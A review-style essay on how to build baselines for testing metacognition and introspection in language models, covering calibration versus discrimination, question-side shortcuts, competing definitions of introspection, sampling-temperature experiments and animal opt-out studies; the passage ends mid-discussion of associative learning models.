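# Baselines for evaluating metacognitive capabilities in AI systems

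## What a test of metacognition measures

Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive states and using that monitoring to guide behaviour. Psychologists have studied it largely through memory. *Building metamemorial knowledge over time*, a study of how people judge their own memory, gives the example of meeting someone whose name you can't recall. A person who feels that they know the name keeps searching for it, and when a name comes to mind, they decide whether they are sure enough to use it. The feeling of knowing is a form of monitoring, while deciding to keep searching or to say the name is a form of control. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* summarises a model by the psychologists Nelson and Narens in which a "meta-level" monitors an "object-level", updates its picture of that level and sets policy accordingly.

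Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have asked whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, do anything similar. This matters because a model that could tell when it was likely to be wrong could say so, look the answer up or pass the question to a person. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that the field has no settled definition of metacognition, and that many authors apply the word to any model that reflects on its output and revises it.

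Scores on metacognition tests are easy to misread because a model can do well without using information about its own states. Any way of doing this is called a shortcut. For example, a model may express doubt about obscure medieval history because the subject is hard for nearly everyone. That doubt will raise its score even if it reflects nothing about which facts the model has stored. Researchers can guard against shortcuts with a baseline, which is a simpler predictor, rule or control condition whose result the metacognition score must beat. The baseline a test needs depends on what the model has to do and how the researcher turns its response into a number.

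### Test formats

In the most common format, the model answers a question and then rates how likely its answer is to be right, much as people do when psychologists ask for a "retrospective confidence judgement". In other tests, the model sees only the question and estimates whether it would answer correctly. The nearest human equivalent is the feeling-of-knowing judgement, in which people predict whether they will later recognise something they learned earlier.

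What a test of metacognition measures depends partly on whether the model assesses itself before or after answering. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, prefer prediction before answering. They argue that once a model can inspect its own answer, judging it can become reading comprehension rather than an assessment of the model's internal state. However, a model may also work out the answer in order to make its prediction. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, put yes-or-no confidence questions to 20 frontier models. On mathematics problems, models trained to reason step by step responded to "can you solve this?" by trying to solve it. A prediction made that way may well be accurate, but it shows skill at mathematics rather than the ability to judge a skill without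 exercising it.

Some tests let the model decline a question or delegate it to someone else, and score those choices instead of asking for a confidence rating. Researchers borrowed this design from work on animals, which cannot report their confidence on a rating scale. Rats, for instance, wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in a decision. These tests measure control as well as monitoring, because the model has to act on what it has monitored. But the choice to decline also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, so a cautious model can decline as often as a badly informed one.

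In the last format, researchers ask models to report on their internal states. Neurofeedback experiments are named after a technique for training people to regulate their own brain activity. Researchers compute a score from a model's internal activations, show the model examples with their scores, and test whether it can report or shift the score. In concept-injection experiments, they add a pattern of activity associated with a concept and ask whether the model detects it. They know the right answer because they added the pattern themselves. Liu and colleagues conclude from the existing experiments that models can sometimes detect such injections, but that the ability is fragile.

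### Where the confidence number comes from

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is verbal confidence, where the model writes "80%" or "I'm fairly sure". Token probabilities are closer to the model's internal computation. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to the letter B can serve as its confidence in B.

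Hidden states lie even further inside the model. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer while processing text. In LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, it has 4,096 entries. Researchers read hidden states with a probe, which is a small classifier. They run the model on a large set of questions, record the hidden state for each question and whether the model answered correctly, and train the probe to predict correctness from the hidden state. Then they test the probe on questions that were not in its training set.

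The result depends on which measure of confidence a test uses. Steyvers and Peters (2025) report in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that token probabilities consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than verbal confidence does. Part of the problem with verbal confidence is the rating scale. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, more than three quarters of the ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three values, and switching to a 0–20 scale improved the scores.

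Probes have access to more information than the other methods, which makes their results harder to interpret. A hidden state encodes the question as well as anything the model has retrieved in response to it, so a successful probe may have learned little more than to recognise the topic. Because the probe is the researcher's tool and not part of the model, it can also extract information that the model never uses. Further evidence is needed to establish whether any of these results depends on a second-order representation (an internal state about another internal state) or on privileged access (an advantage over an outside observer with comparable resources).

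### Calibration and discrimination

A researcher can measure two different things from the confidence number given with each answer. One is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually summarize calibration with expected calibration error, where zero is perfect. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

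Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random scores 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

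A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it answers ten questions, gets seven right, and states 70% confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level, because all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied.

Confidence ratings can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the example of a person who gets 60% of a quiz right and reports 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every error. Her AUROC is 1 because every right answer outranks every wrong one, but her calibration error is 0.38 (0.6 × 0.10 plus 0.4 × 0.80), which is very poor. Real models usually fall between these cases. In an example that Steyvers and Peters plot, GPT-3.5 was overconfident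 on multiple-choice questions but still had an AUROC of 0.778.

Discrimination is more relevant than calibration for detecting self-knowledge. Overall confidence is partly a choice, since a person can decide to be modest and a developer can rescale a model's confidence scores afterward. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order changes calibration error but not AUROC. AUROC tends to rise when the task gets easier, and psychologists developed meta-d′ to correct for this. Moran and Whiting use "calibration" to mean discrimination, so comparing results across papers requires checking which quantity each one reports.

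### Kadavath et al. and what came after

Much of the current work on language models builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). In it, Anthropic researchers studied models of up to 52 billion parameters and introduced two measures that are still in use. For one of them, P(True), the researchers show the model an answer it has proposed and ask whether the answer is true or false. The probability the model assigns to "true" is its confidence. The largest model's answers that scored above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

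P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, made before answering, of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question, counted how many were correct, and trained the model with an extra output to predict that proportion from the question alone. On held-out trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.864. The skill transferred only partly to Lambada, a story-completion task, where the trivia-trained predictor scored 0.606, compared with 0.853 when the training data included Lambada. P(IK) also responded sensibly to context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

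"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" notes in a footnote that a model trained to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer. To test this, the paper compares two models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477. P(IK) therefore contains some information specific to each model, which makes a difference of about six percentage points on average.

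In a second check, the researchers trained both models to predict A's record, and the predictor built from B did as well as the one built from A (both had an AUROC of 0.863). For B's record, the predictor built from B did better, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Most of what P(IK) had learned seems to have been available to either model.

Later work has narrowed the 2022 findings. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with pretrained models that had not yet been trained on human feedback to act as assistants. They found that one assistant model looked badly calibrated, but that a single adjustment to its output probabilities largely fixed this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that post-training also worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, that results vary by task and model, and that models asked to state their confidence in words are mostly overconfident.

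Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, went after the question of what such training teaches. They took ten open models and had them predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Without training, verbal confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, which is to say almost none. After training, confidence read off with a probe reached 0.73. (Some of that jump may come from swapping words for a probe, since both changed at once.)

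On questions close to the training data, such as arithmetic of a familiar kind, the trained confidence tracked accuracy. On more distant questions, it tracked output consistency, meaning how heavily the model's probabilities favour a single option. Accuracy and consistency differ when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer, and in those cases the trained confidence stayed high. Yax and colleagues liken the accuracy-tracking to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model's results topic by topic, which would make it the less introspective of the two signals, though the more accurate.

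### Question-side and model-side information

Seo and colleagues distinguish question-side information from model-side information. Question-side information is what anyone can tell from the question, such as its topic, format and general difficulty. Model-side information is specific to the tested model, such as whether it has stored a particular fact. Only model-side information bears on self-knowledge, but both kinds predict whether an answer will be correct, and an ordinary confidence score mixes them.

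Guessing gets half of all two-option questions right and almost no open-ended ones, so on a test that contains both, a predictor that uses only the question's format will beat chance at predicting which questions a model gets right. A predictor can also learn which topics have faulty answer keys. For example, a key that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field marks "mathematics" wrong. Some tests don't use information about the model at all. The SelfAware dataset tests whether models can separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and it classes "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable regardless of what the model knows about mountains.

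Topic is the easiest shortcut to quantify. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of 500 science questions and 20% of 500 history questions.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 400 | 100 |
| History | 100 | 400 |

A rule that assigns 80% confidence to every science question and 20% to every history question has an AUROC of 0.80. A randomly chosen right answer comes from science with probability 0.8, and a randomly chosen wrong answer comes from history with probability 0.8, so the rule ranks the right answer higher with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With probability 0.32, both answers come from the same subject and tie. A tie counts as half, which adds 0.16 to the 0.64.

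The rule also has zero calibration error. It passes both tests without using any information about individual items. It needs only the model's average score in each subject, which anyone with the test results could look up. Within science or history alone, its AUROC is 0.5.

Fleming and Lau present their measures on the assumption that difficulty stays roughly constant, so that variation in confidence and accuracy comes from noise inside the observer. A psychologist showing people faint patterns on a screen can meet this assumption. The problem arises when the measures are applied to a benchmark that mixes subjects, formats and levels of difficulty. A model can then raise its AUROC as readily by sorting easy questions from hard ones as by using self-knowledge.

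On these thousand questions, a model's confidence should therefore be compared with the AUROC of 0.80 achieved by a rule that uses only the subject heading, not with chance. A predictor with no useful information about the question or the model scores 0.5, so beating 0.5 shows only that the confidence score contains some information about one or the other. If a model's confidence scored 0.82, it would be 0.32 above chance but only 0.02 above the subject-heading rule.

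## Deciding which claim the test is meant to support

Whether a lead of 0.02 over the subject-heading rule matters depends on what the researcher wants to show. A company deciding which answers to send to a human checker can use a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.82, regardless of where the score's information comes from. A researcher who wants to show that the model knows something about itself can cite only the 0.02 lead, which may also have another explanation. Researchers therefore need to decide which claim they want to support before they choose a baseline.

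### Four claims

Suppose a model gives a date for a medieval battle and states 30% confidence in it. The weakest claim a researcher could make is that such ratings are useful, meaning that people who act on them make better decisions than they would without them. A stronger claim is that the 30% depends on information about the model itself, such as the fact that it never stored the date.

A claim of privileged access goes further. It requires evidence that the model judges its answer better than, for example, another model that sees the same question and answer. The strongest claim is that the rating comes from a second-order representation, an internal state with a content like "my answer was a guess". The rival possibility is that a weak memory lowers the rating directly, without the model representing the memory as weak.

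| Claim | Main rival explanation | Baseline or control |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence is useful | A fixed policy or a simple rule would lead to equally good decisions | Always answering, always delegating and a tuned heuristic, all scored with the same costs |
| The confidence depends on model-side information | It reflects only the question's topic, format or general difficulty | A question-only baseline |
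| The model has privileged access | An observer could learn as much from the model's text, or from a similar model | A peer-model baseline with the same information and comparable computing power |
| The report comes from a second-order representation | A first-order signal (one that isn't about another internal state) triggers the report directly | Conditions in which the two accounts predict different reports, plus evidence about the mechanism |

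The claims get harder to establish from top to bottom, but a claim doesn't always imply the ones above it. A model could have privileged access to a state that is no use for any decision. It could also have second-order representations without privileged access, if it inferred its own states from its own text as any reader could.

Researchers disagree mostly about the two strongest claims. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed, although Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Me, Myself, and π* that models on average predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Part of the disagreement is about what would count as success.

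### Definitions of introspection

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a deliberately lightweight definition: a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They don't require privileged access or immediacy (the idea that the mind is directly present to itself), which many philosophers treat as hallmarks of introspection.

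Even this definition excludes many self-reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process, it listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which the model can't do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating how human writers describe their work, so nothing connected the account to what had happened inside the model.

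Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the lightweight definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now accurately report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but they learned of it only by reading a thermometer. Song and colleagues instead define introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation.

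Song and colleagues reason that developers would gain nothing by asking the model if an outside evaluator could do just as well. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could eventually work out almost anything about it. They count computation rather than money, so a model gains no advantage from running on cheaper hardware. They don't expect introspection to be perfectly reliable.

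Because of the word "any" in this definition, one observer that matches the model using the same amount of compute is enough to refute a claim of privileged access. A model that beats three observers might still lose to a fourth that nobody has tried, so a positive result is always provisional.

The outcome also depends on what the observer is allowed to see. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines "strict privileged access" relative to an observer who sees only the model's input and output texts. The model has such access to a quantity if this observer can't reliably recover it, but the model can because its internal states encode it. An observer who could also probe those states, or ask the model more questions, would be harder to beat.

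Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices, such as which condo to buy, by giving each attribute a randomly chosen weight that the model never saw written down. When they asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute, its reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights driving its choices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that an observer confined to a single conversation couldn't have known the weights, but one who collected many of the model's choices could estimate them, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. Collecting those choices takes more computation than asking for one report, however, so a limit on computation may still favour the model.

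### Can a model tell its own temperature?

The dispute between these definitions has centred on sampling temperature. A language model computes token probabilities, and a separate program, the sampler, uses them to pick the next token. Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one token is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is sixteen times as likely at 0.5 and only about two and a half times as likely at 1.5. Text therefore becomes less predictable as the temperature rises, and at high temperatures it is odd or even garbled.

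The user or developer sets the sampling temperature for each request, so a model can't have learned the current value in training. Comșa and Shanahan chose temperature partly for this reason and partly because people have no equivalent that a model could imitate. They tested Gemini Pro 1.0 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. When they simply asked the model to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one, and it sometimes answered as if the question were about body temperature. When they reminded the model that it had this setting, it answered correctly at 0.5 but rambled without answering at 1.5.

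The prompt that worked best gave the model some evidence. It asked for a short sentence about elephants, then a paragraph reflecting on whether its temperature was high or low "given the sentence you wrote", and finally a one-word verdict. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", remarked on the unconventional imagery, and answered "HIGH".

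Comșa and Shanahan count these as genuine, if minimal, cases of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence, and the model's reasoning about the sentence led to an accurate report. They also include two failures at the high temperature setting. In one, the model wrote a plain sentence about "montane african elephants" and judged its temperature to be low because the sentence was short and simple. They chose all of these examples to clarify a concept and didn't measure how often the model was right.

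Song and colleagues object that anyone who reads the sentence can reason the same way. They ran two studies in June 2025 on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the older Gemini models were no longer available. In the first study, they asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They tried every combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 567 trials per model.

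The models' answers followed the wording of the request. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often when the sentence was about a fictional creature than when it was about an elephant.

The second study tested for privileged access. Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and showed them, with a description of the request, to all four models. Each model judged the temperature used to write its own sentences and the other models' sentences. If models had privileged access, their original reflections on their own sentences should have been more accurate than other models' judgements of the same sentences. They weren't, and none of the judgements beat chance.

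This is good evidence that these four models had no privileged access to their temperature in this task, but weaker evidence for preferring one definition to the other. Comșa and Shanahan's definition requires accuracy, so reports no better than guesses fail it too. To separate the definitions, a study would need sentences from which a model can identify its temperature, and would have to show that outsiders do equally well. Gemini Pro 1.0 might have produced such sentences, because Comșa and Shanahan picked it for the way its writing varied with temperature. Aoki and colleagues describe the study as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature, but the outside models did no better than guessing.

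Other work gives better evidence that outsiders can recover the temperature. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the temperature of any text, including human writing, relative to a given language model. The procedure finds the temperature at which that model would have been most likely to produce the text (maximum likelihood). With the open model Qwen3 14B, most collections of text had estimated temperatures close to 1, with jokes at 1.1 and Python code at 0.9.

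A model with real access to its temperature would need to compare the tokens the sampler picked with the probabilities it had assigned to them. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* explains that this would be difficult because the sampler sits outside the model, and the model can't access its final probabilities, only the intermediate computation that led to them. The most informative part of that computation happens in the last layers, which leaves the model little processing in which to use it. The essay adds that a request for a crazy sentence makes the task even harder, because many different words would be about equally suitable. A model's failure to report its temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether it can report other states, such as whether it knows a fact.

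### Requiring a second-order representation

Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense. They require that the report depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and that a second-order representation produce it. They add the second condition because a language model does everything by computing over hidden states. When it classifies a film review as positive, it reads out a hidden state, but nobody takes this as evidence that it introspects on its representation of sentiment.

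They illustrate the difference with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state exceeds a threshold. If tampering with a model usually enlarges its hidden states, the rule will detect tampering reliably. It responds to something inside the model, and its report is about the model. But it works like a smoke alarm, and we don't need to suppose that anything in it represents the hidden state as a hidden state.

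Lindsey (2026) reaches a similar requirement in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a different example. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". It may answer "I am thinking about love" because the question invites the first words and the stimulation produces the last. The report is accurate and the stimulation caused it, but the model recognised nothing about its own state before it spoke. Lindsey therefore requires a report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, to do so without relying on the model's earlier output, and to come from an internal representation of the state. The elephant sentences fail the third requirement because the model learned about its temperature by reading what it had written.

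Lindsey doesn't claim to have demonstrated such representations directly. He tests for them indirectly by asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought, since a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes". Singh and colleagues accept that his concept-injection experiments test for privileged access, but reply that a general detector of unusual activity could also produce the "yes".

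They offer no decisive test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another, but they suggest what would strengthen the case. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate it from the cue that normally triggers it. If the suspected cue is a large hidden state, they can enlarge the state without tampering, or tamper without enlarging it, and check whether the model's report changes with the size or with the tampering.

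Looking inside a model can't settle whether it introspects unless researchers agree on what to look for. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes, as a criterion for introspection, that the model use shared computational structure to make a decision and to report on it. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* uses much the same arrangement to explain apparent introspection without self-examination. A model with a single stored description such as "the assistant likes risks" can use it both to choose a gamble and to call itself a risk-taker.

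### If people infer their own states too

Strict definitions are hard to apply to people, who may infer much of what they know about themselves the same way they infer what others think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes several theories of this kind. Their best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people in a shopping centre why they had chosen one pair of stockings over others. The stockings' position had influenced the choice, but the shoppers didn't know this and denied it when the researchers suggested it. Across such studies, people's explanations of their own behaviour closely matched the guesses of outside observers.

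Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people learn about their own attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, by applying to themselves the ability they use to understand other minds. He thinks people can, however, introspect experiences such as inner speech and visual imagery. According to the encyclopedia, none of the leading theorists holds that people know their own minds only in the way that others know them.

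Song and colleagues' definition compares reliability and doesn't rule out inference, so what matters is whether the evidence is private. The shoppers fail it, which is the right result, because they had no better idea of the cause than a stranger would. But someone who infers what she believes from her inner speech can pass, since nobody else can hear that speech.

Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model could write a sentence about elephants and reason about it in a hidden monologue before answering. A user who saw only the answer would know less than the model, but a developer who could read the monologue would know as much. Song and colleagues reply that hiding the text makes no real difference, because a third party could prompt the model for a sentence and assess it in the same way.

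Carruthers's theory is harder to reconcile with Singh and colleagues' two conditions, second-order representation and privileged access. If Carruthers is right, a person's belief that she wants to leave a party is a second-order representation, but she may have inferred it from evidence available to anyone watching her. Requiring privileged access would exclude this ordinary kind of human self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the inferential view is easier to satisfy, and say they are testing the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states. A model that fails their test may lack that capacity and still know itself about as well as the shoppers did.

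The practical case for comparing a model with an outside observer does not depend on how people come to know their own minds. A developer who wants to replace external checks with the model's own reports needs those reports to contain information that the checks would not provide.

### What a router or an abstention system needs

Many systems that use confidence need only a score that improves decisions, whether or not it reflects self-knowledge. For example, a router sends each question either to a cheap model or to a more capable model or a person, and an abstention system declines to answer when an error seems likely.

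A system can reduce costs without metacognition by using a question's subject heading to decide whether the model or a person should answer it. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 science questions right and 20% of 500 history questions right. Each wrong answer costs $2, and a person can answer any question correctly for $1. Letting the model answer everything costs $1,000, because it makes 500 mistakes, and sending everything to a person also costs $1,000. Sending only the history questions to a person costs $500, and the model's 100 mistakes in science cost another $200. The total is $700, which is 30% less.

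Declining a question at the right moment doesn't require a second-order representation. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers considers memory tests that an animal can opt out of. The animal could succeed by following the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever image comes to mind. This rule refers to the screen, not to the animal's memory. A person might explain the same choice by saying that she couldn't remember, but Carruthers sees little reason to think that the choice depended on any thought about her memory. A language model could likewise decline whenever no answer stands out, without representing its own ignorance.

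For a router, the relevant baselines are the simplest rules that could do the same job. If routing by subject heading saves as much as routing by the model's confidence, the developer can use the subject heading. Testing whether confidence depends on model-side information matters more when the model is likely to change. If the next version is good at history, the subject-heading rule will keep sending history questions to a person until someone refits it, while a confidence score that reflects what the model has stored might adjust without refitting.

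## Rival explanations from animal and human experiments

A language model that declines a question may be responding to its own ignorance or only to the topic. Psychologists have argued over the same ambiguity in animals since 1995, when J. David Smith's group reported that a dolphin would opt out of the hardest trials in a hearing test. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) examines the ways an animal could produce such a result without examining its own mind.

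### The opt-out test

The dolphin heard a tone and had to press one paddle if it was at 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower. The lower tones ranged from 1,200 Hz, which is easy to tell apart from 2,100 Hz, to 2,099 Hz, which is practically impossible to tell apart from it. A third paddle cancelled the trial and replaced it with an easy one. The dolphin could get the most rewards by answering when the tone was clearly low and pressing the third paddle when it was close to 2,100 Hz, and it roughly did this. People who took the same kind of test behaved almost identically.

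Hampton's 2001 experiment tested the memory of rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw an image, waited, and then had to pick that image out of a set. Hampton lengthened the wait until the monkeys did better than chance but still made many mistakes. On some trials, at the end of the wait and before the test images appeared, the monkey could choose whether to take the test. A right answer earned a peanut, while declining the test earned a guaranteed food pellet, which the monkey liked less. On the other trials, it had to take the test.

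The forced trials measure the monkey's accuracy when it can't decline. Suppose it remembers the image half the time and otherwise guesses among four images. Its accuracy on forced trials will be 62.5% (50% from memory plus a quarter of the other 50%). If it declines at random, it will be just as accurate on the trials it accepts, but if it declines whenever it has forgotten, its accuracy on those trials will be 100%. A gap in accuracy between accepted and forced trials therefore shows that the monkey's choices depend on something that predicts its success.

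Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take. They declined the great majority of tests when they had been given no image to remember, and they declined more often after long waits than after short ones. Crystal (2019) writes that this approach came to be considered the gold standard for animal metacognition, partly because Hampton had thought carefully about simpler explanations.

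### Cues from the stimulus and from behaviour

Hampton distinguishes private mechanisms, which use a subject's privileged access to its own cognitive states, from public ones, which use information that others could observe. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory. If a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, you can say yes without searching, and he could have predicted this about as well as you. Both judgements may be accurate, but only the first uses information that other people lack.

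The simplest public mechanism is a learned link between the stimulus and the opt-out response. In the dolphin experiment, the hard tones were also the high ones, so the dolphin could have learned that tones in a certain range seldom led to a reward and pressed the third paddle when it heard them. Hampton suggests testing this by moving the whole task to a new range, with 3,100 Hz as the target and 2,200 to 3,099 Hz as the lower tones. An animal that had learned which tones to avoid would have to relearn them, while one that responded to its own uncertainty would keep declining the hard trials. A language model could similarly learn to decline questions based on their subject heading.

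Animals' own behavior can also give them cues. They tend to take longer over answers they get wrong, and monkeys often look back and forth between the options when they don't know which is right. The dolphin also wavered when tones were close to 2,100 Hz. An animal with no clear response to make will be slow whether or not it knows it is uncertain. It could then learn that, after a delay, opting out brings more reward than answering.

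This possibility complicates an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, in which monkeys answered a question and then bet a large or small number of tokens on their answer. They bet more after right answers, and still did so when the researchers switched from perceptual tests to a memory test. This rules out the explanation that they had only learned which stimuli to bet high or low on. But the monkeys were also slower when they were wrong and when they bet low. Because slowness can signal an error in any task, they may have used it to decide how much to bet.

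Hesitation is hard to classify as public or private. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* notes that an animal can feel its own wavering and observers can see it. It also cites evidence that such behaviour contributes to people's reports of confidence and difficulty. Hesitation therefore carries information about the individual as well as the question, but it gives no privileged access if an observer can use it equally well.

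Response competition can explain opting out without assuming that the animal uses any cue. When an animal sees the answers and the opt-out option together, it can make only one response. If it knows the answer, it responds at once. Otherwise, it isn't strongly drawn to any answer, so it is more likely to do something else, including opting out.

Hampton thinks this could explain an experiment in which researchers hid food in one of several opaque tubes. Monkeys that had watched reached straight for the right tube, while those that hadn't usually bent down to look through the tubes first. The monkeys that looked first may have known that they didn't know where the food was, or they may have had no urge to reach for a particular tube. A multiple-choice test that lists "I don't know" among the answers has the same weakness. Researchers can avoid it by offering the opt-out before or after the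 test, as Hampton did in 2001 and Foote and Crystal did with rats that judged whether durations were short or long.

Hampton's assessment of these experiments shows how rarely one design deals with every alternative:

| Experiment | Stimulus cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys and tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
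| Monkeys betting on answers | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Rats and durations | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys and delayed memory test | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

Hampton concludes by elimination that introspection is the most likely explanation for his 2001 result, but only tentatively, because his list of alternatives is incomplete. For example, a monkey might recognise from its posture or arousal whether it was in an attentive state. This would explain the trials with no image only if seeing an image triggers the attentive state. A decade later, Hampton (2019) wrote that some metacognition in monkeys appears to depend on introspection of private mental states.

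Even so, the experiment is better evidence for privileged access than for a second-order representation, because a weak memory could lead the monkey to decline directly.

### The reward for opting out

Hampton's monkeys got a pellet every time they declined a test, which made opting out attractive in itself. A toy model shows how this attraction, combined with ordinary learning, can look like good judgement.

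Suppose a simulated animal has learned to press left for a stimulus at 0 on some scale, such as duration, and right for a stimulus at 6. Each response generalizes to nearby stimuli with a strength of exp(−d/2), where d is the distance between the current stimulus and the one on which the animal learned that response. Opting out always earns the same small reward, so it has a constant strength of 0.3. The animal makes whichever response is strongest.

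| Stimulus | Left | Right | Opt out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | Left |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.30 | Left |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Left |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.30 | Opt out |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.30 | Right |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.30 | Right |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Right |

The simulated animal opts out at the midpoint, which is the hardest stimulus to classify, even though the model includes no monitoring process. How often it opts out depends on the reward. If the strength of opting out rises to 0.4, the animal also opts out at stimuli 2 and 4, and if that strength falls below 0.22, the animal never opts out. Similarly, rats opted out of hard trials in Foote and Crystal's experiment, where opting out earned food, but not in another experiment, where it earned nothing.

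The toy model can also produce higher accuracy on chosen trials than on forced ones. Animals don't perceive a stimulus the same way every time, so suppose that a stimulus at 2, where the correct answer is left, seems to be at 0.5 on half the trials and at 3.5 on the other half. When it seems to be at 0.5, the animal presses left and is correct. When it seems to be at 3.5, the strongest answer is to press right, at 0.29, just below the 0.30 for opting out. The animal therefore opts out if it can and wrongly presses right if it can't. It gets 100% of its chosen trials correct and 50% of its forced trials.

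This gap appears even though the physical stimulus is the same on every trial, so comparing trials of equal difficulty would not remove it. The animal's choices depend on its internal impression of the stimulus, but it responds directly to that impression and doesn't need to estimate whether it is likely to be right.

### What associative models can and can't fit

Staddon, Jozefowiez and Cerutti fitted a model based on familiar learning principles to the behaviour of Foote and Crystal's rats. Models of this kind persuaded many researchers that apparent metacognition in animals was only conditioning. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, report that a distinguished colleague described seeing these models reproduce the data as a conversion experience.

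Smith and colleagues object that a good fit shows much less than this. They took about 3,000 trials in which a macaque judged whether a box on a screen held sparse or dense dots, or declined to judge. Declining earned nothing and brought up the next trial. They first fitted an associative model much like the toy one, in which the pull of each answer weakens as errors become more common. Its predictions differed from the macaque's response rates by 1.9 percentage points on average.

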